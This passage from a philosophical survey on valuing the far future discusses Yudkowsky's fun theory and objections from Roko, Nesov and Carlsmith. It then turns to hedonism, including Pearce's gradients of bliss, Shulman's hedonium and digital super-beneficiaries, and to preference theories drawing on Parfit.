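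The objection succeeds against the unpleasant feeling of boredom, a human trait that fun theory can do without. It is harder to apply to the preference for novelty behind that feeling. A person who also deleted this preference would become like Peer, the character who happily carves table legs. Peer approves of his life and Yudkowsky doesn't, and the convenience of editing one's brain is no reason to side with Peer. Whether Peer is right depends on whether a good experience is worth less the thousandth time, which hedonists and fun theorists dispute on other grounds.

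### Curiosity as a tool for any mind

Other critics defend boredom but don't think it is especially human. They argue that any capable agent gains from information it doesn't yet have, so almost any advanced mind would be curious and would tire of repetition.

Yudkowsky's usual counterexample is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Like the diner who settles on one restaurant, it would do less research as the gains from research shrank.

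An alien's curiosity would fade as it had fewer days left to enjoy what it discovered. Suppose it gets 90 points of enjoyment a day from its favourite level of a video game. A new level has a 1% chance of giving 95 points a day, and otherwise gives 60. If the alien tries the new level for a day, it loses about 30 points on average, but has a 1% chance of gaining 5 points on every later day, an average gain of 0.05 points per day. Over a thousand remaining days, that adds up to about 50 points, so the alien should try the new level, but over a hundred it adds up to only about 5, so the alien should stick with the old one.

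Longer lives therefore justify more exploring, which seems to support the critics, although the chance of finding something better falls as the search goes on, and one search can serve a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level ever discovered, over and over, while machines without consciousness look for a better one. Such a civilisation could explore as efficiently as possible without anyone in it ever having a new experience.

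A commenter on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize* rejects this picture. The commenter claims to be bored only for instrumental reasons, and sees no basis for saying that creatures like that would create a worthless future. The commenter also argues that nearly any ambitious agent would want to expand through the galaxy, so it makes little sense to expect exploration first and tedious repetition afterwards. Expansion might well keep an agent busy for millions of years, but it would keep the agent learning only if distant stars continued to pose new problems. An agent that had found one good way to use a star might apply it to the next.

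*Varieties of Doom* (2025), a LessWrong essay by a writer known as jdp, updates the argument with experience of language models. These models predict what comes next from what came before, so once a model has repeated a word, it becomes more likely to repeat it again and can get stuck in a loop. A working agent needs some way to break out. jdp thinks boredom may be the same kind of mechanism operating over several timescales, or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. On either account, boredom is closer to a part that any such agent needs in order to run than to something humans happen to like, such as the taste of fat. jdp puts the chance that AI successors would get bored at 90%, but allows that some forms of boredom would be worthless to us.

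The essay applies similar reasoning to Yudkowsky's other requirements. An agent that wireheads, or rewards itself for work it hasn't done, will fail at long tasks, so jdp expects builders to have to solve this problem early and gives successors an 80% chance of avoiding it. jdp also estimates an 80% chance that successors would be conscious, 90% that there would be more than one, 90% that they would keep learning, and 99% that they would care about each other if they wanted to have fun. The product of all six estimates is about 46%. jdp lowers this to roughly a third because the list leaves out other things people might want, and advises readers to take such figures "seriously but not literally".

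jdp also multiplies the chances that each of the six traits would be missing, and gets about 4 in 10 million for a future that keeps nothing of value. But this is the probability that all six are missing at once. If value is fragile, losing any essential trait is enough to ruin the future. On the same estimates, the probability that at least one is missing is about 54%. Both calculations also treat the traits as independent, although a design that left out one of them might well leave out others.

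Fragility combines a claim about what happens if boredom disappears with a claim about how likely that is. The argument that curiosity is useful affects only the second claim. If jdp is right that capable agents need something like boredom, we should worry less about building a successor without it, but a universe that lacked it could still be as dull as Yudkowsky says.

The argument also weakens the charge of parochialism, because a trait that most capable minds share is hardly a local human taste. But a trait can be common without being good. Nearly any agent has a reason to acquire resources, for example, yet few people conclude that hoarding is valuable in itself. A theorist therefore needs a further reason to count curiosity as a good for every mind. Yudkowsky's reason is that humans care about it on reflection, so his view still depends on a human standpoint.

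Agents that look curious can have different reasons for exploring. Rao, in *Intelligence Reconsidered*, contrasts an imagined AI that thinks because it likes thinking with one that explores because exploring will get it more paperclips. *Please don't throw your mind away*, a dialogue about people who do urgent work, describes a related problem in humans. Playful thinking is useful for so many purposes that people start doing it out of duty, and then lose the interest that made it play. As long as new information is useful, both kinds of curiosity may lead to the same behaviour. In a post-instrumental world, where nobody needs to find anything out, only someone who values discovery for itself would keep exploring.

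### Whether human preferences run out

In 2009, a commenter called Roko raised a different problem under Yudkowsky's index to the fun theory series. Both assumed that nothing is good independently of what somebody values. A human brain can hold only a finite amount of information about what it wants. Reading and experience add some of this information, but probably little compared with what everyone has by being human. The preferences a group shares will also usually be simpler than those of any one member.

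Many common wants go unmet today, since people have dull jobs, get depressed and grow old. Roko thought that fixing all this would produce a "low grade utopia" rather like Iain Banks's Culture. It would be well worth having, but only a small amount of information would separate it from the present world. Once people reached it, their preferences would give them little further guidance. Anyone who kept optimising would have to pick up new preferences from chance events, and Roko saw little to look forward to in an eternity of satisfying wishes that he would one day generate at random.

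Roko tried to measure how far a wish can narrow down the future. His example, a wish to understand all of human science and to fall in love with the most compatible person in the world, took about 330 characters, which he counted as 330 bits. A wish of *n* bits can pick out one possibility in 2 to the power *n*, but a galaxy can be arranged in far more than 2 to the power 330 ways. Carl Shulman objected that the wish would have to be far longer if it could not rely on concepts already built into English. Roko accepted this, but noted that someone who wishes to understand all of science asks for a great deal in a few words because she doesn't know what she will find, so she has less idea of what she is asking for.

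Vladimir Nesov answered with an analogy to pi. The series π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) fits on one line, yet it determines every digit of pi, including those nobody has calculated. In the same way, a person's values might determine what would be good in a million years even though she can't imagine it now. Her brain would only have to hold the rule, not all of its results.

Roko found the idea interesting and raised two difficulties. If we treat our values as a program and run it far into the future, tiny accidents, such as someone's hormone levels on the day she made her wish, might determine most of the output. Roko would attribute a feature of the future to our preferences only if it would have survived small changes in our state of mind. He also noted that the hundredth digit of pi makes almost no difference to pi's size, and wondered whether the hundredth day after a technological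 transformation would matter as little.

Nesov replied that calculating a million digits doesn't make the answer more sensitive to noise than calculating a hundred, and that the handwriting on a note doesn't change the formula. He suggested thinking of the later digits as playing out over time, so that each could matter as much when its moment came as the first digits do now.

Both of them could be describing a short rule. For example, the rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) is as compact as the formula for pi. But if two starting values differ by one part in a million, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps nobody could predict one sequence from the other. Pi has no starting value to get slightly wrong, whereas people start from a particular state, with a particular mood and history, so Nesov's analogy works only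 if reflection would cancel out these differences rather than magnify them.

Roko thought the answer would vary from person to person. Some would want to stay fairly normal by human standards and settle into comfortable worlds that suited their politics or religion. Others would follow their curiosity wherever it led. One of them might notice a flock of birds, wonder what it would be like to be a swarm, and try it. That person's path would depend heavily on chance. Roko suggested that only people who wanted to understand reality for its own sake could have both surprise and direction, because the truth they sought didn't depend on how they got there.

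This is awkward for fun theory because Yudkowsky relies on boredom to keep people exploring, and boredom is what sends Roko's explorers off in arbitrary directions. But we may be able to predict how good a path will be even if we can't predict which path someone will take. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January. One explorer might become a swarm and another a composer, depending on which they happened to notice first, and both lives might be very good by human values, with neither better than the other. Roko's argument does show that human values may leave much of the far future undecided. That would be a serious objection only if some of the undecided paths were much worse than others and we couldn't use our values to tell which.

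### Whose values count as human

Roko and Nesov both spoke of human preferences as though people largely shared them. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens to the fragility claim if they do not. People's values differ, and if small differences are enough to ruin a future, the values of most humans might ruin it for the rest.

Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one in which the same experience replays endlessly and one in which feelings correspond to nothing real. Carlsmith has friends who would accept one or the other. If they still accepted it after careful reflection, they would be like paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Two hedonists might likewise pursue precise but slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, and each would think the other had wasted the galaxies.

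People agree more about ordinary cases than extreme ones. Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first all think that we should give to charity and shouldn't rob the poor. Alexander suggests that their principles, taken to extremes, would call respectively for a universe of drugged rats, endless hymns inside giant jewelled cubes, and strict libertarianism. Carlsmith adds that classical and negative utilitarians can be alike in almost every way, yet negative utilitarians who care only about preventing suffering may prefer an empty universe to the blissful one that classical utilitarians want.

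Yudkowsky's defenders can say that humans share bodies, brains and upbringings, and would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky founded, expects the first AI minds to have a tangle of conflicting drives and to resolve the conflicts in ways that depend on small accidents. Carlsmith thinks this is a fair description of humans too. Humans start out closer to one another than to an AI, but the argument for fragility doesn't include a threshold for how close they must be to end up agreeing. Many human values also favor particular people. If Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, they could agree about what makes a life good and still disagree about who should have one.

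At its extreme, this distrust means each person can trust only herself, and perhaps only her present self, since reading a book tomorrow might slightly change her values. Carlsmith uses this extreme case to show that part of the original argument needs qualifying. He doesn't endorse the view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many people, given complete power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

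A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar argument from population growth. If we were worse off whenever powerful beings with different values joined the world, then ordinary births would be bad for us, because each one reduces our share of power. Yet people seem unlikely to be better off, even in selfish terms, with a world population of 800 million than with 8 billion. The comparison has limits, as the commenter partly concedes, because children grow up within their parents' culture and don't form a single bloc against everyone else.

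Carlsmith suggests that the trouble comes largely from imagining one agent with total power. Humans have never had identical values, and they live together with the help of laws, incentives and limits on what they can do to one another. Dividing power wouldn't be enough by itself. A society of many AIs that each wanted a different kind of office supply might be little better than a world full of paperclips, and people who care about good things would still need enough power to protect those things.

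The objection seriously weakens the idea of a single human standpoint, but not fun theory's human content, since a list of goods can be sound even if some people reject it. If most humans' values are similar enough that they would judge each other's futures good, then value can survive some variation, and some non-human minds might be similar enough as well. If they are not, preserving "human values" would not be enough to save the future, because people would still have to settle which humans' values to preserve. Yudkowsky partly answers this by proposing to choose good rules, the same for everyone, and then leave individual lives alone. People with different values could live under such rules without agreeing on what to do with a galaxy, but they would still have to agree on the rules and on how to divide what the rules don't cover.

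### Filling the universe with what we like

*disgust at utility maximization*, a short forum post, concludes that "fun theory refutes itself". Its writer is repelled by the thought of turning the raw material of the universe into things that tickle primitive human drives. The writer argues that an AI that fills the universe with paperclips seems monstrous because it treats everything as material for a goal that means nothing to anyone else, and that people who filled it with human fun would be doing much the same thing. The writer also finds it odd to want to give a human everything she wants, since nobody would think of giving an ant endless artificial pleasure.

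A commenter replies that human desires needn't be primitive, since they include altruism and the love of beauty. The writer objects that these noble desires came from the same source as the selfish ones and would be hard to separate from them. But a desire's origin doesn't determine its worth. People can value the sympathy that evolution gave them and still try to give up the enjoyment of cruelty that also came from it.

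The comparison with paperclips holds only in that, in both cases, an agent shapes the universe by its own values. That would also be true of someone who preferred a universe full of alien civilisations, or one that nobody had touched, so it can't be what makes the paperclips bad. A universe of paperclips contains nobody for whom anything goes well. Yudkowsky wants one full of conscious beings who live by their own choices, and he would be glad for them to have pleasures that meant nothing to him. If the objection is to human content, it therefore doesn't apply to most of what he proposes.

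The comparison obscures another possible source of the writer's disgust, a dislike of arranging everything for maximum effect, whatever the goal. The writer objects even when some powerful process perfectly satisfies a being's own desires. Yudkowsky shares some of this dislike when he asks that no superior mind choreograph people's lives, but he objects for their sake. Someone who felt it more strongly might want to leave most of the galaxies alone, even if nobody lived there to benefit. That would be a disagreement about what to value, and she too would be arguing from a human standpoint.

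## Valuing good experience in any kind of mind

Hedonists judge a life only by how it feels to whoever lives it. They can answer the charge of parochialism because, on their view, pleasure and suffering matter wherever they occur, so a theory of value doesn't need a list of human pastimes. For example, they can judge a solitary alien's life by whether the alien is enjoying itself, without working out whether friendship would be good for it. *Hedonism* (2015) names Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill among the view's historical defenders.

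### Why only experience might matter

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) defines hedonism as the claim that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives were equally well off. The definition doesn't refer to any particular species or activity. Bramble accepts hedonism mainly because he thinks nothing can benefit or harm a being without changing what its experiences are like.

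Bramble supports this with an argument about death. If fame or success could benefit a woman without affecting her experiences, it could still benefit her after she died. But he thinks nothing benefits the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson dearly wanted people to appreciate their work and won enormous admiration after their deaths, yet their lives still seem unfortunate. Bramble admits this isn't decisive, because posthumous success might do a person a little good without making up for years of loneliness. A preference theorist could also say that part of the tragedy is that Van Gogh never found out how well his life had gone.

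Ranking whole futures also requires a reason to count everyone's experiences. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal pleasures and pains, whoever has them, and prefer the future with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. David Pearce, a British philosopher who has argued since the 1990s for abolishing suffering, defends this impartiality in an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*. He argues that a person in agony can't seriously doubt that it is bad, and since she is special only to herself, agony must be bad for any being that feels it. He suggests that a doubter would change her mind if her brain were temporarily linked to another person's and she felt that person's pain directly.

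Pearce's argument might not persuade an egoist. She would want the pain to stop, but perhaps only because she was now in pain too. She can agree that pain is bad for everyone who suffers it and still deny that this gives her a reason to help. The argument works better on people who already care about strangers. They are troubled by how suffering feels, which doesn't depend on the sufferer's shape or ancestry, so they have no good reason to care only about strangers who resemble them.

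### Gradients of bliss

Pearce would replace pain with what he calls gradients of bliss. Suppose human experience now runs from −10, the worst agony, to +10, the greatest joy, with zero as neutral. He imagines editing human genes so that it runs from +70 to +100. Someone who touched a hot stove might fall from 90 to 72, and she would pull her hand away to get the 18 points back. The drop would warn her of harm, as pain does now, but even her worst moments would be far better than anyone's best today.

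Pearce proposes that people live with gradients of bliss, since constant maximum bliss could not guide them. He contrasts this with wireheading, in which an electrode stimulates the brain directly, and describes rats that press a lever for such stimulation until they collapse. People with gradients of bliss could keep their projects, their relationships and their interest in the real world.

Nobody has shown that a mind could function on gradients of bliss alone. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* treats this as an open question, because it is unclear why animals evolved to feel both pleasure and pain rather than just one. Pearce hopes to learn from people who are naturally cheerful nearly all the time, but even they presumably feel pain when they burn themselves.

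A common objection is that people need misery to appreciate happiness. Pearce answers that it would be absurd to tell someone in lifelong pain that she isn't really suffering because she has nothing to compare it with. He also doubts that many people would urge a civilisation that had abolished suffering to bring it back. This is a good reply to anyone who values suffering for itself. Yudkowsky is more worried about losing challenge and the chance of failure, but Pearce's gradients of well-being leave room for both, since failing could still feel much worse than succeeding.

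### Hedonium

A human brain does many things besides produce pleasure, so a hedonist who wanted as much pleasure as possible would look for something more efficient. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, introduced the word "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces the most pleasure possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same with pain. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used even a modest share of its resources for hedonium or dolorium, the pleasure and pain of humans and animals would hardly affect the total.

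Suppose each joule used for hedonium yields *H* units of pleasure and each joule used for dolorium yields *D* units of pain. A civilisation that uses *x* joules for hedonium and *y* for dolorium has a balance of *Hx* − *Dy*. If *H* equals *D*, the balance is positive whenever *x* is larger than *y*. If *D* were ten times *H*, *x* would have to be more than ten times *y* for the balance to be positive.

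Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal, even though the worst human pains seem stronger than the best human pleasures. He attributes that difference to evolution. An animal with a deadly injury may lose all its future offspring, while a single mating gains it far less, so pain had to be more urgent than pleasure. Engineers trying to maximise pleasure would not face this constraint.

One commenter replies that a doctor can cause horrific pain by stimulating a nerve, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answers that evolved bodies tie pain to damage, which is easy to detect in one place, and that artificial minds need not work this way. Knutsson (2017) points out that dolorium might be cheaper or easier to develop than hedonium even if running it used exactly as much energy.

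The symmetry also assumes that pleasure can go as far above neutral as pain goes below it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If so, a perfectly content mind has nothing to gain, and hedonium would be no better than peace of mind. Shulman separates such questions from the moral weight of suffering. Two people could agree that *H* equals *D* and still disagree about how much pleasure would justify creating a given amount of pain.

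Even a civilisation that wanted hedonium might end up making dolorium. Another of Shulman's commenters imagines rivals threatening to produce vast amounts of pain unless the hedonists hand over their resources. Shulman asks in reply whether such threats would be any more common than promises of extreme pleasure. The commenter also expects competition to favour groups that spend their energy on reproducing, which would leave little hedonium or dolorium.

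### Minds that gain more from resources

Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from each sacrifice than others lose. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020). They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

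Digital minds could have more good experience than humans in several ways. They might need much less energy than human bodies. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designers could also weaken the tolerance and boredom that reduce human pleasure, make possible a bliss that no human brain could produce, or make the minds think faster so that each experienced more in a calendar year.

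Suppose two digital minds, Ada and Bea, each run on 20 watts for a year. Ada thinks at human speed and experiences one year. Bea thinks a thousand times faster and experiences a thousand years. If both enjoy themselves 80% of the time, and equally intensely, Ada has 0.8 years of good experience and Bea has 800.

Bea's advantage comes from needing less energy to think, since speed alone would not give it to her. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware, at least until the speed was well beyond human. On Ada's hardware, a mind a thousand times faster would draw about 20,000 watts. It would use up the year's energy in under nine hours and, like Ada, live through one subjective year. Bea can keep going only because her hardware uses a thousandth as much energy for each subjective year. The same hardware could instead run a thousand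 minds at human speed, which would live the same 800 years between them. By running fast, Bea gets all of those years herself, which matters to people who would rather benefit those who already exist than create new ones.

The comparison would change if the experiences differed in quality. Ada would come out ahead if her pleasures were two thousand times as intense as Bea's. Bramble would also consider how varied Bea's years were. He holds that exactly repeating an earlier pleasure adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, though it may refresh a person for something new. If Bea lived the same delightful year a thousand times, a hedonist who simply adds up pleasure would count every year, but Bramble would say the repetitions in themselves did her no good.

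The best size for a mind is also unclear. A hedonist should build enormous numbers of tiny minds if a mind's capacity for welfare grows more slowly than the resources it needs, and a few giant ones if that capacity grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be human.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises the problem that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, yet count rapid copying as one way to create them. If a billion digital minds each benefited as much as a human does, they could together have a very strong claim, although none would be a utility monster. Whether such a claim belongs to one mind or many matters to someone who compares individual claims one at a time, but not to a utilitarian who only adds up welfare.

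Simple utilitarians would give everything to super-beneficiaries once they existed, and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. A utilitarian would count this as a loss of only about one part in ten thousand. Humans might still find it over 90% as good as having everything, because total wealth would be so large. Pearce suggests something similar for hedonium, with a complex civilisation of blissful people surrounded by a vast expanse of it. A strict maximiser would still regard the human share as waste, but she might accept it to avoid conflict or in case her theory was wrong.

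### The experience machine

Nozick also devised the best-known objection to hedonism. In the 1989 version that Bramble quotes, a machine can give you any experiences you want for the rest of your life. You could have the experience of writing a great poem, or of loving someone who loved you back, and you would not remember having plugged in. The argument can run as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, how well your life goes for you depends only on how it feels from the inside.
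2. The machine could make your life feel at least as good from the inside as any life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, no life outside the machine would be better for you than plugging in.
4. Some lives outside the machine would be better for you.
5. So hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a hedonist can't give up the claim that only how a life feels from the inside matters. She must therefore deny that a life outside the machine would be better, or that the machine could do what Nozick describes.

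Most hedonists accept that plugging into the experience machine would be best and try to explain why it seems otherwise. People may be imagining a machine that could break down, or experiences that feel slightly fake. They may prefer the life they are used to. Or they may be judging whether plugging in would be right instead of whether it would be good for them. Pearce thinks escaping into the machine would be wrong while the world still has terrible problems, but he would love to enter one in old age once those problems were solved.

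Even so, Bramble thinks plugging in would be worse, because the machine might not be able to provide the best experiences. The full pleasures of love may require somebody who really loves you. False friends miss emotional cues and say slightly the wrong things, and a person can feel the difference for years without working out what is missing. Bramble points out that many people would happily enter a shared machine with their friends and family. He also suspects that entering a machine would make you no worse off if it calculated exactly what you would have experienced outside and gave you that experience.

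The popularity of the shared machine fits an objective-list theory just as well, because most such lists include friendship with real people. Bramble's reply also becomes less convincing as technology improves. A machine that could supply an entire life might learn to behave exactly as a loving friend would, and Bramble accepts that plugging in would then be best. He gives little weight to intuitions against this, because people today have no clear idea how such a machine would work. People who had built one would know, and if they still wanted to be loved by someone real, they would have to decide whether they cared about more than how being loved felt.

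### Recognising pleasure in unfamiliar minds

Hedonists who aim to treat all minds equally can still fail to do so if they can't tell which ones feel pleasure. People learn to recognise pleasure from other humans and from animals. Katz (2008) suggests that in mammals, and perhaps birds, evolution favoured young that displayed their feelings in ways their caregivers could easily understand, because the young depended on those caregivers for food, warmth and comfort. An engineered mind need not have this link between feeling and display. Its makers could build it to smile without feeling pleasure, or to feel great pleasure without showing it.

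Philosophers disagree about what makes an experience pleasant. Felt-quality theorists say that an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. Attitude theorists say that it is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it for its own sake. They argue that drowsing on a warm beach and gulping a cold beer have no feeling in common. Bramble, who defends a felt-quality theory, replies that people are bad at observing their own experience. For example, someone may not realise that a whining refrigerator has been spoiling her morning until it stops.

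If a digital mind kept returning to an internal state, and investigators could show that the state was conscious and that the mind wanted it for its own sake, an attitude theorist would call it a pleasure. A felt-quality theorist would say the investigators still had to find out what the state felt like, which they might never learn from watching the mind's choices. There is a similar dispute about pain. *What Makes Pains Unpleasant? (2012)* rejects explanations based on a wish to stop the pain, or on a kind of command within the experience, and proposes that unpleasant pains have content that evaluates something. A programmer looking for commands and another looking for evaluations could disagree about which of a program's states are painful.

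Comparing pleasures is another difficulty. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single hedonic dimension, though it acknowledges that there are intuitions both for and against this. Without a common scale, a hedonist might know that Ada and Bea were both enjoying themselves but be unable to say who was enjoying herself more.

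Pearce doubts that either of them could feel anything. A waking brain somehow combines the activity of billions of neurons into a unified experience, and he thinks ordinary digital computers, including those that run language models, can't do this, though he concedes he could be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and they note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious. On Pearce's view, a galaxy of digital minds would contain no pleasure, while on some of these theories even an old laptop might contain some. Pearce also thinks we don't know what hedonium would be like, because countless separate specks of pleasure could be very different from one large experience.

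Great efficiency can make these doubts look less important than they are. If Bea has only a 1% chance of feeling the pleasures her designers intended, she still has an expected 8 years of good experience, ten times as many as a human who enjoys 80% of a year. But if there is also a 1% chance that her designers have mistaken suffering for pleasure, and that she would suffer just as intensely for those 800 years, the expected benefit disappears. A civilisation that filled galaxies with hedonium based on a false theory could create nothing of value, or an enormous amount of pain.

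### One good or one taste

Hedonism assumes very little that is specific to humans, because it values enjoyment regardless of what a mind enjoys. A critic can still ask why enjoyment should determine how good every life is. Bramble reports the complaint that hedonism is just "a list theory with a very small list", and that a person who cares nothing for pleasure has no more reason to accept it than a hermit has to accept friendship as a good.

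Bramble answers with the example of a retired colonel who despises tender feelings. When his long-lost daughter comes back into his life, he begins to feel love for her and sincerely wishes he didn't. Bramble thinks these feelings could be the best things that ever happen to him. Many people will agree that the colonel is better off, but an objective-list theorist could attribute some of the benefit to his relationship with his daughter.

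In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette argues that pleasure and goodness are conceptually connected, and opposes the idea that values are only personal or cultural preferences. If she is right, or if Pearce is right that the badness of agony is part of the experience, hedonists can claim to judge futures by a fact about pleasure that any mind capable of feeling it could discover, without relying on a human standpoint.

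Such arguments can show at most that pleasure is good. Most theorists who believe in several basic goods already accept that, and disagree with hedonists only over whether pleasure is the only one (Pummer 2017). To exclude the others, hedonists need something like Bramble's claim that nothing can benefit a being without affecting its experiences, and his argument for that claim relies on contested judgements about human lives. If a mind that feels neither pleasure nor pain spent centuries trying to reconstruct the history of its star, a hedonist would have to say that neither success nor failure would affect its welfare. The hedonist may be right, but our own lives are full of pleasure and pain, so we are poorly placed to be confident about it.

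### How the four test futures feel from the inside

A hedonist would be pleased that everyone in the free society is happy, but would think most of the available resources were being wasted. People could edit their brains to enjoy life far more, and digital minds could use the energy more efficiently. Freedom would matter to her only if it made people happier.

The bliss minds would rank highest if she simply added up pleasure. Nozick's argument has less force against them than against a person in his experience machine, because nobody has deceived them about having friends or writing poems. Bramble would think less of their lives because their pleasure never changes. He would say that a million years of it does them no more good than the first moments, and that someone with many different deep pleasures could be better off.

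The contented minds have satisfied wishes but feel almost nothing pleasant, so a hedonist would see little value in their lives, even though they would turn down larger lives. An attitude theorist would need to check whether they want their faint sensations for their own sake. If they do, those sensations count as pleasures, and the minds' makers might be able to make a faint sensation very pleasant by making the minds want it strongly enough.

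A hedonist would judge the strange minds' future by whether their experiences are pleasant. Nobody in it is in pain, but an experience can be rich and intense without being enjoyable. If the minds enjoy their centuries of work, she would welcome them and would not care that no human could share their tastes. If the work merely absorbs them, she would see little good in it for them, however much it matters to them.

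## Valuing what each person wants or is free to do

Someone who finds hedonism too narrow and distrusts lists of human goods can let each person decide what makes their own life good. Preference theorists look at whether people get what they want. Capability theorists look at what people are able to do and be, and let them choose among the possibilities. Neither group has to decide in advance whether a good life includes friendship, music or centuries of solitary contemplation. But people with advanced technology could design wants, and the beings who have them, which makes it less clear why satisfying a want should count as a benefit.

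### Which wants count

Even before people can edit their desires, preference theorists have to choose which desires count. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a reason not to count them all. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. Parfit finds it implausible that the stranger's recovery would make Parfit's own life better. What he calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, avoids this result. It still implies that an exile who tried hard to be a good father has a worse life if his mistakes ruin his children's lives.

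A person's wants can also depend on what she chooses. Parfit compares going to a party with staying at home to read *King Lear*, and supposes he would regret neither choice. If only his actual preferences counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He therefore includes the preferences he would have had after choosing differently, and compares their strength. If he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone out, staying in is better for him.

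This works because an evening out changes few of a person's desires. With plasticity, someone choosing between two lives could edit her desires to be passionately glad of either, so her later approval would show only which edit she had made. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon her most important goals and the people she loves, but raises her lifetime satisfaction. If only total satisfaction matters, she should take it. The writer thinks taking it could still be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has now.

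### Three ways to score a life

Suppose an engineer builds a mind called Dot, whose only desire is for a lamp to stay lit, and the lamp never goes out. Mara, an ordinary woman, has a hundred equally strong desires, and sixty are satisfied. Dot therefore has a higher percentage of her desires satisfied than Mara does, 100% compared with 60%.

The ranking can change on what Parfit calls Summative theories, which add a positive number for each satisfied desire and a negative number for each unsatisfied one, with larger numbers for stronger desires. If every desire has a strength of 1, Dot scores 1 and Mara scores 60 − 40 = 20. But if the engineer makes Dot want her lamp fifty times as strongly as Mara wants any one thing, Dot scores 50 and ranks above Mara.

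| Measure | Dot | Mara | A cheap way to raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of desires satisfied | 100% | 60% | Delete desires that are hard to satisfy |
| Number satisfied minus number unsatisfied | 1 | 20 | Add trivial desires |
| The same, weighted by strength | 50 | 20 | Strengthen a desire that is already satisfied |

Mara could reach 100% by forgetting forty desires, even if one of them was for her sister to get well. To raise Dot's number, the engineer could give her about a million desires, one for the lamp to be lit at each second of the next twelve days. This might not change anything, because wanting the lamp lit for twelve days might already count as a million desires. Weighting desires by strength avoids this puzzle but requires a common scale for Dot's desires and Mara's. An engineer who wanted the highest score for the fewest resources might fill galaxies with Dots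 and lamps, as a strict hedonist might fill them with hedonium.

Parfit argues against the Summative theories with the example of an addictive drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become painful after an hour, but you have ample supplies and never wait that long. You regret being an addict, but less strongly than you want the drug each morning. Summative theories therefore imply that whoever addicted you has made your life better.

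Parfit argues that we shouldn't ignore a desire just because the person would rather not have it. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would rather not have that desire. If it didn't count, her pain couldn't be bad for her. He prefers to appeal to global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, such as an addict's preference to be free of the drug.

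Global preferences also help us judge very long lives. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living. If we add up each day's satisfied desires, the long life eventually has the higher total, but he thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he led. People who could live for as long as they liked might face a similar choice.

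An engineer can install a global preference too. If the drug also made you approve of being an addict, you would have no regrets to appeal to. You could still point out that you objected beforehand, but Dot had no earlier self to object. A preference theorist might reply that creating a desire in order to satisfy it benefits nobody. This would remove the reason to build more Dots, but it would also imply that raising a child whose wishes mostly come true does no good in itself, since the child's desires are new too.

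Some preference theorists may accept that Dot's life goes well for her. Parfit discusses a man, imagined by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on different lawns, even though he knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics. Many people would let him have the life he wants and even call it good. But if his informed preference makes this the best life for him, then someone who most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being caught would also have the best life for him if he succeeded. Parfit notes that Henry Sidgwick avoided such results by asking what a person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This requires a standard for what is worth wanting, which preference theorists had hoped to do without.

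### Wants that circumstances or other people create

People can adjust their desires to what they can get, even when nobody has engineered those desires. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A girl whose village has no school for girls may stop wanting to read, and if we count the share of satisfied desires, she is then better off than a friend who still hopes to learn. Adapting can also be sensible, as when a runner loses a leg and takes up chess. Both the girl and the runner may say they have what they want, so someone who thinks only the girl has lost out needs a reason other than how satisfied they are.

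One proposal is to count only desires that people form autonomously, meaning for themselves and without manipulation. Elija Perrier, in *Post-AGI Economies* (April 2026), holds that satisfying a desire someone else has induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed for herself. The proposal clearly excludes the cravings of customers whom a company has secretly hooked on its product. Ordinary desires are harder to classify, because most of them come from parents, schools and evolution before people can reflect on any of them. The desire for pain to stop, for example, surely counts, even though nobody reasons her way to it.

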